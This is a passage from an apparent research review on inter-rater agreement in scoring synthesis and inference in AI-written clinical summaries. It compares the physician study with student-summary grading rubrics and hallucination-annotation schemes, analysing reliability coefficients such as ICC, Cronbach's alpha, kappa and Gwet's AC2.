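Synthesis is the exception, with a converted ICC of 0.24, lower than its alpha of 0.31. This is probably because some synthesis scores are missing, since physicians who saw no need for abstraction recorded "not applicable". The developers' Cronbach's alpha for each item also suggests missing scores, because it must equal the unconverted ICC when every rater has scored every summary. The two match to three decimal places for the other seven items, but for synthesis Cronbach's alpha is 0.666 and the unconverted ICC is 0.611.

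The totals allow a rough estimate of how many scores are missing. The form has eleven questions, counting the abstraction check and the two questions on stigmatizing language, so 779 complete evaluations would contain 8,569 answers. The physicians gave 8,329, 240 fewer. If skipped synthesis scores account for the whole gap, physicians answered "not applicable" in about 31% of evaluations, and each summary had about 3.5 synthesis scores on average instead of five. Putting 3.5 into the formula gives a single-rater ICC of 0.31, the same as alpha. The true value is probably between 0.24 and 0.31.

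Either value is low for a hospital that has one physician check each summary. For an average synthesis score with an ICC of 0.80, the hospital would need between 9 and 13 physicians, compared with six for accuracy and two for citations. At about eleven minutes per evaluation, 13 physicians would together spend more than two hours on one summary. The five-rater figure is more relevant to research that combines several physicians' scores into a standard, as Croxford and colleagues did when they used summaries from this study to test automatic graders.

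### Why the pooled figure looks better

The developers' main result is an ICC of 0.867 for the whole form. Only citations and succinctness have higher ICCs individually, and the eight items average 0.76. The pooled alpha of 0.575 is also well above the average item alpha of 0.43.

Pooling scores across items can raise measured agreement because physicians score some items higher than others for nearly every summary. The developers presumably treated each item on each summary as a separate thing to rate. The median score was 5 for comprehensibility and 3 for organization, and raters who share that pattern will look consistent even if they disagree about which summaries are clearest or best organized.

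As an extreme example, suppose five raters score hundreds of summaries by tossing coins, giving each summary a 4 or 5 for comprehensibility and a 2 or 3 for organization. Their ICC on each item is about zero. Pooling the two items raises the ICC for the average of the five raters to about 0.95, even though the scores are useless for telling a good summary from a bad one. The ICC rises because every rater scores comprehensibility about two points higher than organization.

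The physicians in the study did far better than that, since they agreed to some extent on every item. Very little can still be inferred about synthesis from the pooled figure, because synthesis is only one of eight items and has fewer scores than the others. Deschepper (2026) reports a similar pattern for AI-written discharge summaries, with a high ICC for the global score and lower agreement on individual items.

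### Disagreement about whether abstraction was called for

The synthesis coefficients leave out the physicians' first decision, which was whether the notes offered an opportunity for abstraction. The physicians agreed unanimously on this for only 10 of 117 summaries (8.5%).

The physicians were unanimous on ten of the 117 summaries, and how that compares with chance depends on how many physicians rated each one. Five is the likelier number, because the developers calculated the item coefficients "across our five evaluators", and five ratings of each summary would use 585 of the 779 evaluations. Five people answering yes or no by coin toss would be unanimous 6.25% of the time, or on about seven of the 117 summaries. Ten is slightly more than that, but chance could easily explain the difference. If only four physicians rated each summary, coin tosses would produce unanimity 12.5% of the time,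 or on about 15 summaries, and the physicians' agreement would be slightly worse than chance.

Real raters may also favor one answer over the other. If five physicians each said yes 60% of the time, without regard to the notes, they would all agree on 8.8% of summaries, almost exactly the observed figure.

Unanimity is a demanding standard, though. If each summary had a right answer and each of the five physicians independently found it 80% of the time, most people would call them fairly good raters, yet they would be unanimous on only a third of the summaries. Unanimity would fall to 8.5% if each were right only about 59% of the time.

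One unusual rater could also explain the low unanimity. If four physicians always agreed and nearly always said yes, while the fifth always said no, all five would rarely agree even though the question was clear to four of them. An agreement coefficient for the abstraction check would help distinguish this from general confusion, but the developers did not publish one.

The missing answers suggest that physicians disagreed partly because their habits differed. If physicians said yes in about 69% of evaluations, as the rough count implies, five who each said yes at that rate would be unanimous 16% of the time by chance. The observed figure is about half that. One explanation is that some physicians looked for whether facts could be combined, and others for whether they needed to be.

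The same physicians answered two yes-or-no questions about stigmatizing language, and they were unanimous for 61% of the notes and 87% of the summaries. This is weak evidence that they recognized the same language, because stigmatizing language may be uncommon, and raters who mostly answer no will often agree by chance. Five raters who each flagged one set of notes in ten at random would be unanimous 59% of the time.

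The developers added the abstraction check because they considered both extraction and abstraction subjective to judge. In practice, the check moved some of the disagreement outside what the synthesis coefficient measures.

### How synthesis relates to the other items

The developers also ran a factor analysis, a method for finding groups of items whose scores rise and fall together. Each group, called a factor, may reflect one underlying quality. An item's loading, which ranges from −1 to 1, measures how closely the item follows a factor, with 0 meaning no relation.

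The four factors retained in the analysis together explained 58% of the variation in the scores of 118 summaries. Organization (0.81), citations (0.73), succinctness (0.65) and usefulness (0.44) loaded on the first factor. One factor consisted almost entirely of comprehensibility, and another of accuracy. Thoroughness had the highest loading on the last factor, and usefulness also loaded on it to a lesser extent.

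Synthesis did not fit any of the four factors well, and together they account for only about 13% of the variation in synthesis scores. Its largest loading was −0.35, on the thoroughness factor, so summaries that physicians considered more thorough tended to score a little lower for synthesis. This may be because a writer can be thorough by listing everything but has to leave things out to write an integrated overview.

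The developers attributed this to the difficulty of judging abstraction. Noisy scores do weaken correlations, but noise can't be the whole explanation, because an average with a reliability of 0.61 can still correlate at up to about 0.78 with a perfectly measured quality. A strong link to organization or usefulness should therefore have been visible. Synthesis may be a separate skill, and the scale could also be at fault, since its scores don't rise steadily with any one quality.

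The results also depend on the choice of four factors. Comprehensibility and accuracy fit well partly because each had its own factor, and a factor with only one item is nearly the same as the item itself. With a fifth factor, synthesis might have had its own too. Physicians may therefore still be able to measure synthesis, but the analysis does show that a hospital can't infer a program's synthesis score from its scores on the other items.

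### How much bunched scores explain

Of all the items on the form, physicians agreed least on comprehensibility. This is evidence against blaming the low agreement on synthesis itself, since a physician can judge whether a sentence is clear without drawing any conclusion about the patient. Agreement was probably low because nearly all the summaries were clear. No summary got a 1, and at least half of all the scores were 5s. When summaries hardly differ, a few scattered 4s make up most of the variation, and a coefficient that depends on differences between summaries will be low. The developers acknowledge that skewed scores affected the reliability figures for comprehensibility, accuracy and synthesis.

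Measured agreement can depend heavily on the coefficient used. In *Quality Assessment of Physician Discharge Summaries*, Bentheim, Fehring and colleagues (2026) had five physicians rate 20 German discharge summaries with a new 12-item form. For language and clarity, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.02, which is practically no agreement beyond chance, but another coefficient, Gwet's AC2, was 0.88 for the same scores. The form's three domains also ranked in opposite orders on the two coefficients, with medical content having the highest alpha (0.49) and the lowest AC2 (0.72).

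When nearly all scores are the same, kappa and alpha give a high estimate of chance agreement, meaning how often raters would match by luck, while Gwet's coefficients give a low one. For the earlier pair of raters, who agreed on 80% of summaries and each answered yes nine times out of ten, Cohen's kappa was −0.11. Gwet's method estimates their chance agreement at only 18% and gives a coefficient of 0.76.

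In a Dutch study, *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026), two clinicians rated each of 292 AI summaries and said whether they would trust it for routine use. Both trusted 249, both rejected 9, and they split on 34, so they agreed 88% of the time. Their agreement is about 0.28 with the usual correction for chance and about 0.86 with Gwet's method. The higher figure is the right one for someone who wants to know how often a second clinician would give the same answer. But a hospital looking for bad summaries should care more that both clinicians rejected only about a fifth of the 43 summaries that at least one of them did not trust.

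Synthesis scores on the PDSQI-9 were also bunched, with the middle half between 3 and 4. The fairest comparison is with usefulness, because its scores have the same median and middle half. The alpha for usefulness is 0.348, only slightly above the 0.308 for synthesis, and the 95% confidence intervals mostly overlap. By this comparison, synthesis is about as hard to rate as other broad judgements about a summary.

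The alpha intervals for accuracy (0.220 to 0.565) and synthesis (0.206 to 0.409) also overlap. The ICC intervals do not, but they are implausibly narrow. For accuracy, the interval around the ICC of 0.791 runs from 0.790 to 0.793, while the interval around Cronbach's alpha, which has the same value, runs from 0.724 to 0.845. The study therefore gives good evidence that physicians agree less about synthesis than about citations or succinctness, but only weak evidence that they agree less about synthesis than about accuracy. Bunched scores don't explain the poor result on the abstraction check, because unanimity would have been high if nearly everyone had given the same answer.

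The test conditions may also have made agreement higher than it would be in a hospital. Half the summaries came from smaller models that had received only bad instructions, and raters can easily agree that a summary full of deliberate mistakes is worse than a careful one. Summaries from one reasonably good program will vary less in quality, so a hospital that uses such a program would probably get lower agreement coefficients.

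### Studies that left out or changed the item

Several clinical studies of AI summaries did not test how far raters agree about synthesis. Mehri and colleagues, for example, scored only completeness, correctness and conciseness. The AI tool's instructions also discouraged unsupported inferences, so it had not been asked for much synthesis. A missed connection could still lower the completeness score. Of the 20 AI summaries with very low completeness scores, half did not describe the patient's clinical course and a quarter omitted the diagnosis.

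The clinicians agreed very closely on the correctness of the AI summaries, with an AC2 of 0.93. But most of their scores were at or near the top of the scale. They also did not have access to the patients' full records, so they could judge whether a summary was plausible but could not check it against everything the program had used.

*Impact of a Digital Scribe System on Clinical Documentation Time and Quality*, which predates the PDSQI-9 study, also had no synthesis question. Medical students listened to a mock consultation and rated summaries of it on seven items, for a maximum of 35 points. The median score was 31 for summaries other students had written, 29 for AI summaries students had edited, and 25 for unedited AI summaries.

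An example in the paper shows what such a form can miss. A patient reports a sudden tearing pain in the chest that spreads to the shoulder blades, and the patient's father had vascular disease. This is close to the textbook description of aortic dissection, a life-threatening tear in the wall of the body's main artery. The student's summary, the AI summary and the edited version all record the pain and some of the family history, but none mentions aortic dissection. A rater might have marked them down for usefulness or thoroughness because of this, but the form had no synthesis item, so we can't tell from the scores whether anyone noticed.

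Raters still judge inferences when a study drops the synthesis item. In *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients*, Wrenn, Behrens and colleagues (2026) studied 31 phone calls in which doctors arranged to transfer patients with suspected heart attacks to Vanderbilt University Medical Center. GPT-4o summarized a transcript of each call, and two of seven resident physicians listened to the recording and rated the summary. The researchers removed the synthesis item as not applicable and added one for freedom from hallucination. They defined a hallucination as any information a rater could not verify in the recording.

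Under that definition, a correct inference could count as a hallucination, and the residents applied it that way. In one call, the doctors mentioned that the patient had cirrhosis and an altered mental state. The summary named hepatic encephalopathy, a disorder of brain function caused by liver disease. Nobody had said this, so the residents marked it as a hallucination, although they did not report it as inaccurate. They did the same when the program used vital signs, or a description of the patient as pale or sweating, to infer whether the patient's circulation was stable. A physician using the PDSQI-9 might have given credit for these inferences when scoring synthesis.

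The program also made real mistakes, such as reporting that a patient had received a drug when the doctor had only said it was ready to give. Fabrications and valid inferences both lowered the same score, so the average of 4.4 for freedom from hallucination doesn't show how often the program invented something. Wrenn and colleagues suggest scoring the two separately.

The residents gave identical scores 62% of the time across all eight items, but the average weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that gives partial credit for near misses, was only 0.19. Much of the gap is probably due to bunched scores, since every item averaged at least 4.4. The kappa values are also very unstable, ranging from −0.23 to 1. Any two residents rated at most two calls together, so each value comes from no more than 16 pairs of scores. The form had no item for synthesis, so the average doesn't measure agreement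 on it. But in the five calls where the residents disagreed most, freedom from hallucination was one of the three items with the largest differences. One resident, who often commented on inferences that the recording did not state, rated all five of these calls.

In the Norwegian study *AI Scribe in Specialized Rehabilitation*, Engan, Landstad and colleagues (2026) kept the synthesis item from the PDQI-9 but changed its meaning. The original item concerns the note author's understanding of the patient. Because an AI program that had listened to the consultation wrote these notes, the researchers instead asked the clinicians rating them whether the note "reflects my understanding of the patient's status". Thirty physicians and psychologists each rated one note. Synthesis averaged 4.1 out of 5, the same as accuracy and slightly above thoroughness, which was lowest at 3.9. Physicians gave synthesis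 an average of 4.2 and psychologists 4.0, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The new question is easier to answer because clinicians know what they thought of their own patients. But it makes agreement between raters almost impossible to test. A second rater who was not at the consultation has no understanding of the patient to compare with the note, and one who was there might have understood the patient differently. A high score may also mean only that the program repeated what the clinician said aloud.

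The clinicians' comments suggest that they would have disagreed about how much the program should infer. Some valued its suggestions for the assessment section of the note and for follow-up treatment. Another found its recommendations for next steps "often not very useful", and one warned that the program added interpretations that clinicians might not fully stand behind. Each clinician was describing different notes, though, so the comments may differ because the program did better in some consultations than in others.

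## How examiners grade copying and rewording in student summaries

Examiners worry about copying because a student can copy a sentence without understanding it, whereas a physician who finds a copied sentence in an AI-written summary mainly wants to know whether it is correct and in the right context. *Source text borrowing in an integrated reading/writing assessment* (2012) describes the concern that heavy use of the source's language may hide gaps in a student's English and make the score inaccurate.

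### From near copy to substantial revision

Keck (2006), in *The Use of Paraphrase in Summary Writing*, developed a four-level scale for how far a student's wording departs from the source's. A coder first looks for attempted paraphrases, which are stretches of the summary that draw on the source and change at least one word. New punctuation or a switch from singular to plural does not count as changing a word.

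The coder then calculates what share of the paraphrase consists of "unique links". Setoodeh explains in *The Effect of Proficiency and Task Type on the Use of Paraphrase* that these are content words or copied strings that are not frequent in the source. Frequent words don't count against the student because it is hard to summarize an article about algae, for example, without using the word "algae".

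Suppose an article contains this sentence: "Heavy rain washed fertilizer from nearby farms into the lake, and algae soon covered the surface." Here are four invented versions of it.

| Level | Share of words in unique links | Student's version | Share in this version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near copy | 50% or more | "Heavy rain carried fertilizer from nearby farms into the lake, and algae quickly covered the surface." | 14 of 16 words (88%) |
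| Minimal revision | 20–49% | "After storms, fertilizer from nearby farms ran downhill and made the lake's algae multiply." | 4 of 14 (29%) |
| Moderate revision | 1–19% | "Algae spread across the lake after storms carried in fertilizer used by local growers." | 1 of 14 (7%) |
| Substantial revision | None | "Runoff from agriculture turned the lake green." | 0 of 7 |

Keck compared summaries by 79 native speakers of English and 74 second-language writers, all university students. Both groups used about five paraphrases per summary, but the second-language writers produced more near copies and the native speakers more moderate and substantial revisions. Setoodeh found a similar pattern among 127 Iranian students of English. The weakest of three groups averaged 1.68 near copies per student, while the other two averaged about 0.5. In interviews, students from the weakest group said their own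 sentences would be less correct and less beautiful than the originals. Copying was a reasonable choice for them, but it also reflected their limited English, as examiners suspect.

Coders can apply this scale consistently because it mostly involves counting. Setoodeh reports a reliability of 0.93 between two coders who identified the paraphrases in a sample of the students' writing. But the scale measures only distance from the source's wording. The false sentence "Factory waste turned the lake green" also has no unique links. A student who joins two copied facts with a well-founded "because" has synthesized them, but the sentence would count as a near copy. Another student could reach the top level by replacing every word with a synonym, without drawing any conclusion.

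### What raters accept as borrowing

Examiners also have to decide how much borrowing to tolerate. Weigle and Montee studied this in 2012 with raters of Georgia State University's English test, in which applicants read two texts and write an essay in response. According to Sami, in *Raters’ Perceptions of the Appropriateness of Textual Borrowing in Integrated Writing Tasks*, the raters disagreed about how serious different kinds of borrowing were, such as long quotations and slightly reworded passages with no mention of the source. These are hard to rank because a student who quotes at length is open about the borrowing but shows little English, while one who rewords a passage this way doesn't acknowledge the borrowing at all.

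Sami planned a follow-up in which ten trained raters would read paragraphs from eight essays and score the borrowing for appropriateness from 1 to 5. That would have helped show what borrowing each rater considered acceptable, but the abstract describes only the results Sami expected.

Gebril and Plakans (2014), in *Assembling validity evidence for assessing academic writing*, interviewed two raters and had them think aloud as they marked. The raters tried to locate the borrowed information, checked how the student had cited it, and judged how well the student had used it. They focused on surface features in weak essays and on more sophisticated questions in advanced ones. They also had trouble telling borrowed language from the student's own. Two raters are too few to show how common any of this is, but if others work the same way, scores of 2 and 4 for source use may be based on different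 evidence.

*Operationalizing the reading-into-writing construct in analytic rating scales* (Lestari and Brunfaut, 2023) is the most detailed rater study. Twenty English teachers marked 147 exam scripts in which candidates used four short texts to write a magazine article. Each teacher marked 35 scripts twice, four to six weeks apart, using a different four-point scale each time.

The two scales set different limits on copying. On the first, a script with "very limited lifting" could still earn a 3 for "Reading for Writing", while "heavy lifting" was listed under a score of 1. The second mentioned copying only at the lowest level of "Source Use", as "frequent verbatim use". Neither scale defined "heavy" or "frequent" by a number of words.

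Each teacher graded fairly consistently, but some were much harsher than others. On the first scale, the odds of getting the higher of two neighboring scores were about 16 times better with the most lenient teacher than with the harshest. This comparison covers all the criteria together, including grammar and organization.

Some teachers also graded source use more leniently or harshly than their general severity would predict. One scored it 0.35 points higher on the first scale and 0.52 higher on the second, while another scored it 0.28 and 0.25 points lower. These differences persisted across two scales and several weeks, so they look more like settled opinions than careless marking. A hospital that checks only whether its raters are harsh or lenient overall would miss them.

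The teachers found it harder to judge how candidates had used their reading than to judge the writing itself, probably in part because of the rubric. "Reading for Writing" was the worst of the four criteria on the first scale at separating strong scripts from weak ones, while "Source Use" was the best on the second scale. Lestari and Brunfaut suggest that the problem was the anchor for a 2, which required candidates to show full and accurate understanding of more than half of the source material. Teachers may therefore have counted ideas and given a 1 to anyone who fell short.

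Earlier findings are also mixed. In Lestari and Brunfaut's review, Shin and Ewert (2015) found lower reliability for source use than for other criteria, but Ohta and colleagues (2018) found that it was the most reliable of five criteria. Low agreement on borrowing is therefore not inevitable, and a better rubric may help. But the two scales in the 2023 study also differed in length and detail, so its results can't be attributed to any one change in wording.

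### Giving credit for links between texts

Most of these criteria reward students for rewording or for choosing the right material. *Designing and Researching an Intertextual Reading-Into-Writing Summary Task* (Owen, 2023) describes an Oxford University Press summary task that also calls for synthesis. Candidates read two texts totaling about 300 words and combine them in a summary of no more than 100 words. Owen argues that markers should give higher scores for explicit links between the texts, especially links that a reader has to infer.

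The sample task shows how a test writer can build in such a link. An extract from a psychology textbook identifies two main kinds of "experimenter effects", in which researchers distort their own results, but explains only the kind that involves no contact with the subjects. A lecture transcript then describes a study of rats in a maze. Researchers who believed their rats were intelligent got better results, apparently because they treated the rats better. A good summary would present the rat study as an example of the second kind, which neither text does by itself. As with Brown and Day's missing topic sentences, the markers know about the link in advance.

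Seven assessors scored 24 of these summaries and 24 ordinary essays, and their reliability was similar for both. But source use was part of all four criteria (task fulfilment, organization, grammar and vocabulary), so there is no separate agreement figure for the links. An assessor might have rewarded a good link under organization or task fulfilment, and the scores would not show which.

### Scoring paraphrase separately from content

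Some school rubrics do separate wording from content. Morris, Crossley and colleagues (2024), in *Formative Feedback on Student-Authored Summaries in Intelligent Textbooks Using Large Language Models*, used 4,690 summaries of 101 texts, each scored by two expert raters. The paraphrase item has these levels:

- 1: heavy reliance on copied language
- 2: some original wording, with copied or nearly copied passages
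- 3: appropriate paraphrasing
- 4: substantial evidence of appropriate paraphrasing

The first two levels resemble the lower end of the Keck scale, but the top two depend on what a rater considers "appropriate".

The scores fell into two groups, which the researchers called content and wording. Content covered main point, details, cohesion and objective language, while wording covered paraphrasing and the range of the student's own language. A student can therefore do well on content and badly on wording, for example by copying all the right sentences.

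Synthesis has no separate item, but it affects the main-point score. A summary needs a topic sentence to score above a 2, and that sentence must state the main idea to score a 4. If the source has no such sentence, students must write their own. Raters credit that sentence under content and careful rewording under wording. This division is more useful than a single item for "abstraction" because synthesis and rewording are different skills.

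Trained raters used a similar rubric to score a much larger set of summaries for CommonLit, an online reading program. Two raters scored each of the 11,213 summaries, which students in grades 3 to 12 had written about six texts. Morris and colleagues also had two new raters score 113 summaries that people recruited online had written about an economics textbook. The table shows the raters' agreement as quadratic weighted kappa, a form of weighted kappa in which a two-point difference counts four times as much as a one-point difference.

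| Item | CommonLit students | Economics textbook |
|---|---|---|
| Main point | 0.617 | 0.567 |
| Details | 0.673 | 0.611 |
| Organization | 0.694 | 0.485 |
| Objective language | 0.683 | 0.320 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.532 | 0.730 |
| Language beyond the source | 0.653 | 0.531 |

Raters agreed least on paraphrasing in the CommonLit set and most on it in the economics set. The CommonLit raters gave identical paraphrasing scores 65% of the time, and nearly all their other scores were one point apart. They may have had trouble with rearranged clauses, which are harder to recognize than replaced words. But the economics raters faced the same difficulty and agreed more, even without the original training procedure.

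The difference may arise because the people recruited online varied more in how much they copied. In the set of 4,690 summaries, paraphrasing scores varied more than scores for any other item, and a wider spread tends to raise kappa. The second set is also small, so chance may account for part of the difference. Neither set supports the claim that paraphrasing is generally the hardest thing to grade.

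Another approach is to use yes-or-no questions. With a rubric for grades 3 to 5 from Houston ISD, the public school district in Houston, Texas, the teacher answers whether the student has written the story elements in their own words. If so, the teacher can consider a score of 3 or 4. The PDSQI-9's abstraction check is similar, but the physician answers a question about the source rather than the summary, so a "no" removes the item, whereas the teacher's "no" counts against the student.

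### Turning findings into clinical concepts

Medical schools grade summaries that are closer to those written in hospitals. A student examines a real or simulated patient and condenses the case into a short statement, often a single sentence. One published rubric includes an item called "transformation", which covers turning findings into medical terms, such as writing "fever" instead of a temperature of 39.4 °C. Raters score it from 0 (none) to 2 (appropriate).

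The transformation item covers only the simplest kind of synthesis, comparable to "poorly controlled" in the diabetes example. It does not cover naming a cause.

*Automatic analysis of summary statements in virtual patients* (2020) compared a program's scores with manual ratings of 125 statements. Few students fully transformed the findings. In the manual ratings, 58 statements scored 0, 55 scored 1 and 11 scored 2, with one missing from the published counts. The program and the manual ratings matched on 69.6% of statements for transformation and, according to the paper, on 93.6% for factual accuracy, but kappa was higher for transformation (0.484 against 0.366).

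The accuracy percentage seems to be a mistake. The published counts show 111 matches out of 125, which is 88.8%, and the kappa of 0.366 follows from those counts. Accuracy still has the higher percentage and the lower kappa because nearly all the statements were rated accurate, 108 of them manually and 118 by the program. With ratings that high, about 82% agreement would be expected by chance.

The transformation scores were more evenly spread, so chance alone would produce only about 42% agreement, and a 70% match is a larger improvement over that. In all but one of the mismatches, the two scores differed by one point.

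Kappa is more useful to a teacher who wants to catch errors, because the program flagged only 5 of the 17 statements manually rated as inaccurate. Neither figure measures how well two physicians would agree, because one of the two raters was a program. Still, the result shows that the item requiring more judgement won't always have the lower kappa.

### Copying in a test and copying for a reader

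Examiners use a summary to judge what its writer can do, so they have good reason to penalize copying even when the result is accurate and clear. The same applies to a developer testing whether a program can reason. The textbook software that Morris and colleagues describe rejects a summary that borrows heavily from the source, without scoring its content. It might also reject an AI summary that reproduced a doctor's orders exactly.

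An exact copy may be the best version for the physician reading the summary. If the notes say "metformin 500 mg twice daily", rewording adds nothing and risks an error. A near copy could be the most dangerous version, because the one changed word might be the dose. Transformation can also lose useful detail. "Fever" is a useful heading, but a physician following an infection may need the 39.4 °C as well. A paraphrase score can describe an AI summary's style, but including it in a total quality score would penalize the program for copying details that the physician needs word for word.

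The methods for checking raters are easier to transfer. A hospital could ask all its physicians to score the same few summaries, look for anyone who is unusually strict or lenient about synthesis in particular, and discuss those cases with them. Lestari and Brunfaut suggest using their results for this kind of individual feedback. The hospital could also include a few prepared records with a known link between two notes, as in the task with the rats.

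## Deciding whether an inference is supported by the source

On a rating form, evaluators give a summary one score for each quality. In error annotation, they instead mark the words, sentences or claims that the source does not support. Comparing their marks makes it easier to find the inferences that some evaluators accept and others reject.

### Contradicting the source and adding to it

*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes intrinsic hallucinations, which misrepresent information in the source and often contradict it, from extrinsic hallucinations, which add information the source does not contain. Later researchers still use this distinction.

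One example is a news article about Zac Goldsmith, the Conservative candidate for mayor of London. A program wrote "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan", which is intrinsic because the article mentions Khan only as Goldsmith's likely rival. Another program called the candidate "Nigel Goldsmith", which is extrinsic because the name Nigel does not appear in the article. A third program added that the election was in 2016, which was correct even though the article did not give the year.

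Three annotators marked the unsupported words in one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. Each article had five summaries, one by a BBC journalist and four by different programs. In 76.9% of the journalists' summaries, all three annotators agreed on at least one unsupported word. The journalists had written these sentences as introductions to the articles, so they often included facts that the rest of the article did not repeat. An evaluator who allowed no additions would therefore reject most of the journalists' summaries, although they were presumably true.

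The annotators then checked the programs' unsupported summaries against Wikipedia and Google. According to Maynez and colleagues, even the best program's hallucinations were wrong more than 90% of the time. But the researchers counted a summary as true only if all three annotators confirmed everything in it. The correct "2016" would have earned no credit, because the same sentence names a made-up politician, Zac Goldwin.

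Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, got a more favorable result by checking names, places, dates and numbers one at a time. They found 2,838 of these in 800 summaries that a program called BART wrote of BBC articles. Of those BART had added, 441 were true and 421 were false or impossible to confirm. For example, BART expanded "Mr Juncker" to "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker", which is correct and helps a reader who does not know him.

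The annotators agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.81, probably because they could look up the answers. Annotators can't check many clinical inferences this way, such as why a particular patient's blood sugar is high.

The programs in both studies were much weaker than today's language models, so the error rates are mainly of historical interest. The distinction between misrepresenting the source and adding to it has lasted, but it doesn't separate good inferences from bad ones. Maynez and colleagues described an article that mentions Barack Obama and the office of president without connecting them. A journalist who writes "President Obama" has combined the two correctly, but Maynez and colleagues classified this as an intrinsic hallucination. They thought summaries should be free to use true background knowledge, but noted that researchers had not agreed on this.

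### Benign and questionable additions

Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FaithBench*, gave annotators a way to record inferences that are unsupported but reasonable. Ten language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each summarized 66 short passages. Annotators then marked any suspect words with one of three labels:

- Unwanted: the words contradict the passage, or add something that is neither inferable from it nor true.
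- Benign: the words are clearly unsupported by the passage, but common sense, reasoning or world knowledge makes them acceptable to a reader.
- Questionable: people may disagree about whether the words are unsupported at all.

Rounding a delay of 2 hours 45 minutes to "almost 3 hours" is questionable. Another passage says that 23% of students at the University of Mississippi belong to minorities and that its international students come from 90 nations. Summarizing this as a "diverse student body" is benign. The benign label lets an annotator record that this synthesis goes beyond the passage without treating it as a mistake.

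The line between "benign" and "unwanted" is not always clear, even in the paper's own examples. One passage names the directors and screenwriters of *Finding Dory*, and the annotators labeled the inference that it is a film benign. Another passage reports 77,984 confirmed cases across China and other countries in February 2020. The summary calls them cases of a disease, and the annotators labeled this unwanted because it could not be inferred with certainty. The inference about the disease seems at least as safe as the one about the film.

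Two or three annotators usually labeled each summary, first alone and then in discussion. They could keep their own labels if they were confident. Agreement in the first round was sometimes as low as zero. After discussion, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.748 for telling fully supported summaries from unwanted ones. It fell to 0.679 when benign summaries counted as supported, and to 0.58 when questionable ones formed a third group. The drop suggests that much of the disagreement left after discussion was over the middle labels.

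These figures come from unusually hard cases, since Bao and colleagues chose passages whose summaries had caused automatic detectors to disagree. They also gave each summary the worst label an annotator had given to any part of it, so a single disputed phrase could change the result.

Whether benign additions count against a model also affects its rank. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked fourth of the ten models when only unwanted content counted, but tied for seventh when questionable and benign content counted too. A hospital that forbids all unsupported inferences might therefore choose a different model than a hospital that allows sensible ones.

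### Inferences that need outside knowledge

Readers differ on which additions they find acceptable. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tried to replace that judgment with a logical test. In its definitions, D is the source document, E is knowledge of the outside world and s is a sentence in the summary. D ⊨ s means that s must be true if D is, and ¬s means that s is false. The last column of the table below applies these definitions to the diabetes notes.

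| Label | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly supported | D ⊨ s, and everything in s has an equivalent in D | "The patient's HbA1c is 9.2%." |
| Implicitly supported | D ⊨ s, but part of s has no direct equivalent in D | "The patient's HbA1c is above 9%." |
| Out-dependent | D alone does not imply s, but D and E together do | "The patient's diabetes is poorly controlled." |
| Fabricated | D does not contradict s, but D and E together do not imply it | "Poor diet caused the high HbA1c." |
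| Contradicting | D ⊨ ¬s | "The patient follows the recommended diet." |

If a sentence has several readings that would receive different labels, annotators call it ambiguous.

The out-dependent label covers a common source of disagreement. One article says the golfer Jack Nicklaus became the youngest person to wear a green jacket, and its summary says he won the Masters Tournament. A golf fan will see this as a rewording, but someone who doesn't know that Masters winners receive a green jacket will see an unsupported claim. Under this scheme, both can use the out-dependent label, and they must link to a reliable page that confirms the connection.

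Two graduate students labeled 2,044 sentences, some written by models released in 2025. About 74% were explicitly or implicitly supported, 15% were fabricated or contradicting, 9% were out-dependent (they relied on outside knowledge), and fewer than 1% were ambiguous. For GPT-5, about 6% of sentences were fabricated or contradicting, but 16% were out-dependent or ambiguous. Raters judging a model like this will see many more sentences that depend on outside knowledge or interpretation than plainly wrong ones.

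The scheme works less well for conclusions that are only probable. "Poor diet caused the high HbA1c" is a reasonable guess, but it gets the same fabricated label as "The patient has stopped taking metformin", for which there is no evidence. "Diet may be contributing" avoids that label because it follows from the notes and general medical knowledge. A program could therefore avoid the label by hedging every explanation, and the annotation would not distinguish likely causes from unlikely ones.

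Ding and colleagues also rechecked some sentences that Bao and colleagues had used, and concluded that several disagreements came from mistakes. In one article, golfers tied a record by making five holes-in-one on the same day. The summary says Camilo Villegas tied the record by making two. Of the four original annotators, two called this claim questionable and one called it benign. The claim is false because the record was for all the players together.

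The new labels can be doubtful too. Another article says Turkey insisted that a Russian jet had ignored warnings to leave "its airspace", and the summary changes this to "Syrian airspace". The original annotators unanimously labelled the change unwanted. Ding and colleagues label it ambiguous because of "its", but the natural reading is that Turkey meant its own airspace.

### Claims about a whole story

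Inferences about fiction are harder to check because the evidence may be spread over hundreds of pages and the narrator may be unreliable. For *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) dealt with the length by hiring 14 people who had already read one or more of 26 recent books. Five language models summarized the books, and GPT-4 divided the summaries into 3,158 claims. The readers judged whether each claim was faithful, unfaithful, partly supported or impossible to verify, and quoted evidence where they could.

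The researchers analyzed 205 of the unfaithful claims. About half required indirect reasoning to reject, while the text directly contradicted only 37%. For example, one claim was that a character "stirs up tensions" with a palace server. The reader rejected it because the encounter showed only that someone was being protective. No sentence in the book says there was no tension, so the reader had to judge the scene as a whole.

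Even true claims could be hard to document. One reader could tell immediately whether a book "grapples with the scars of colonialism" but struggled to find a quotation that proved it. Another said that the right citation for a claim about writing style would be the whole book. This is a problem for any form that requires evidence for every statement, because a broad synthesis may rest on too many passages to cite.

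Kim and colleagues found a second reader for two of the books. The two readers agreed on 105 of 115 claims (91.3%), with a kappa of 0.62. This is fairly good agreement for a task this difficult, though two books are a small sample.

Annotators who agree more often may still miss errors. In *STORYSUMM*, Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (2024) used three methods to check 96 AI summaries of short stories from Reddit. After merging the results and removing false alarms from the third method, they concluded that 60 contained errors.

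| Method | Summaries judged faithful | Unfaithful summaries found, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Three freelancers checked each sentence | 64% | 35 |
| Three of the researchers checked each summary and discussed it | 55% | 43 |
| Three other freelancers checked each summary with a list of possible errors from GPT-4 | 32% | 50 |

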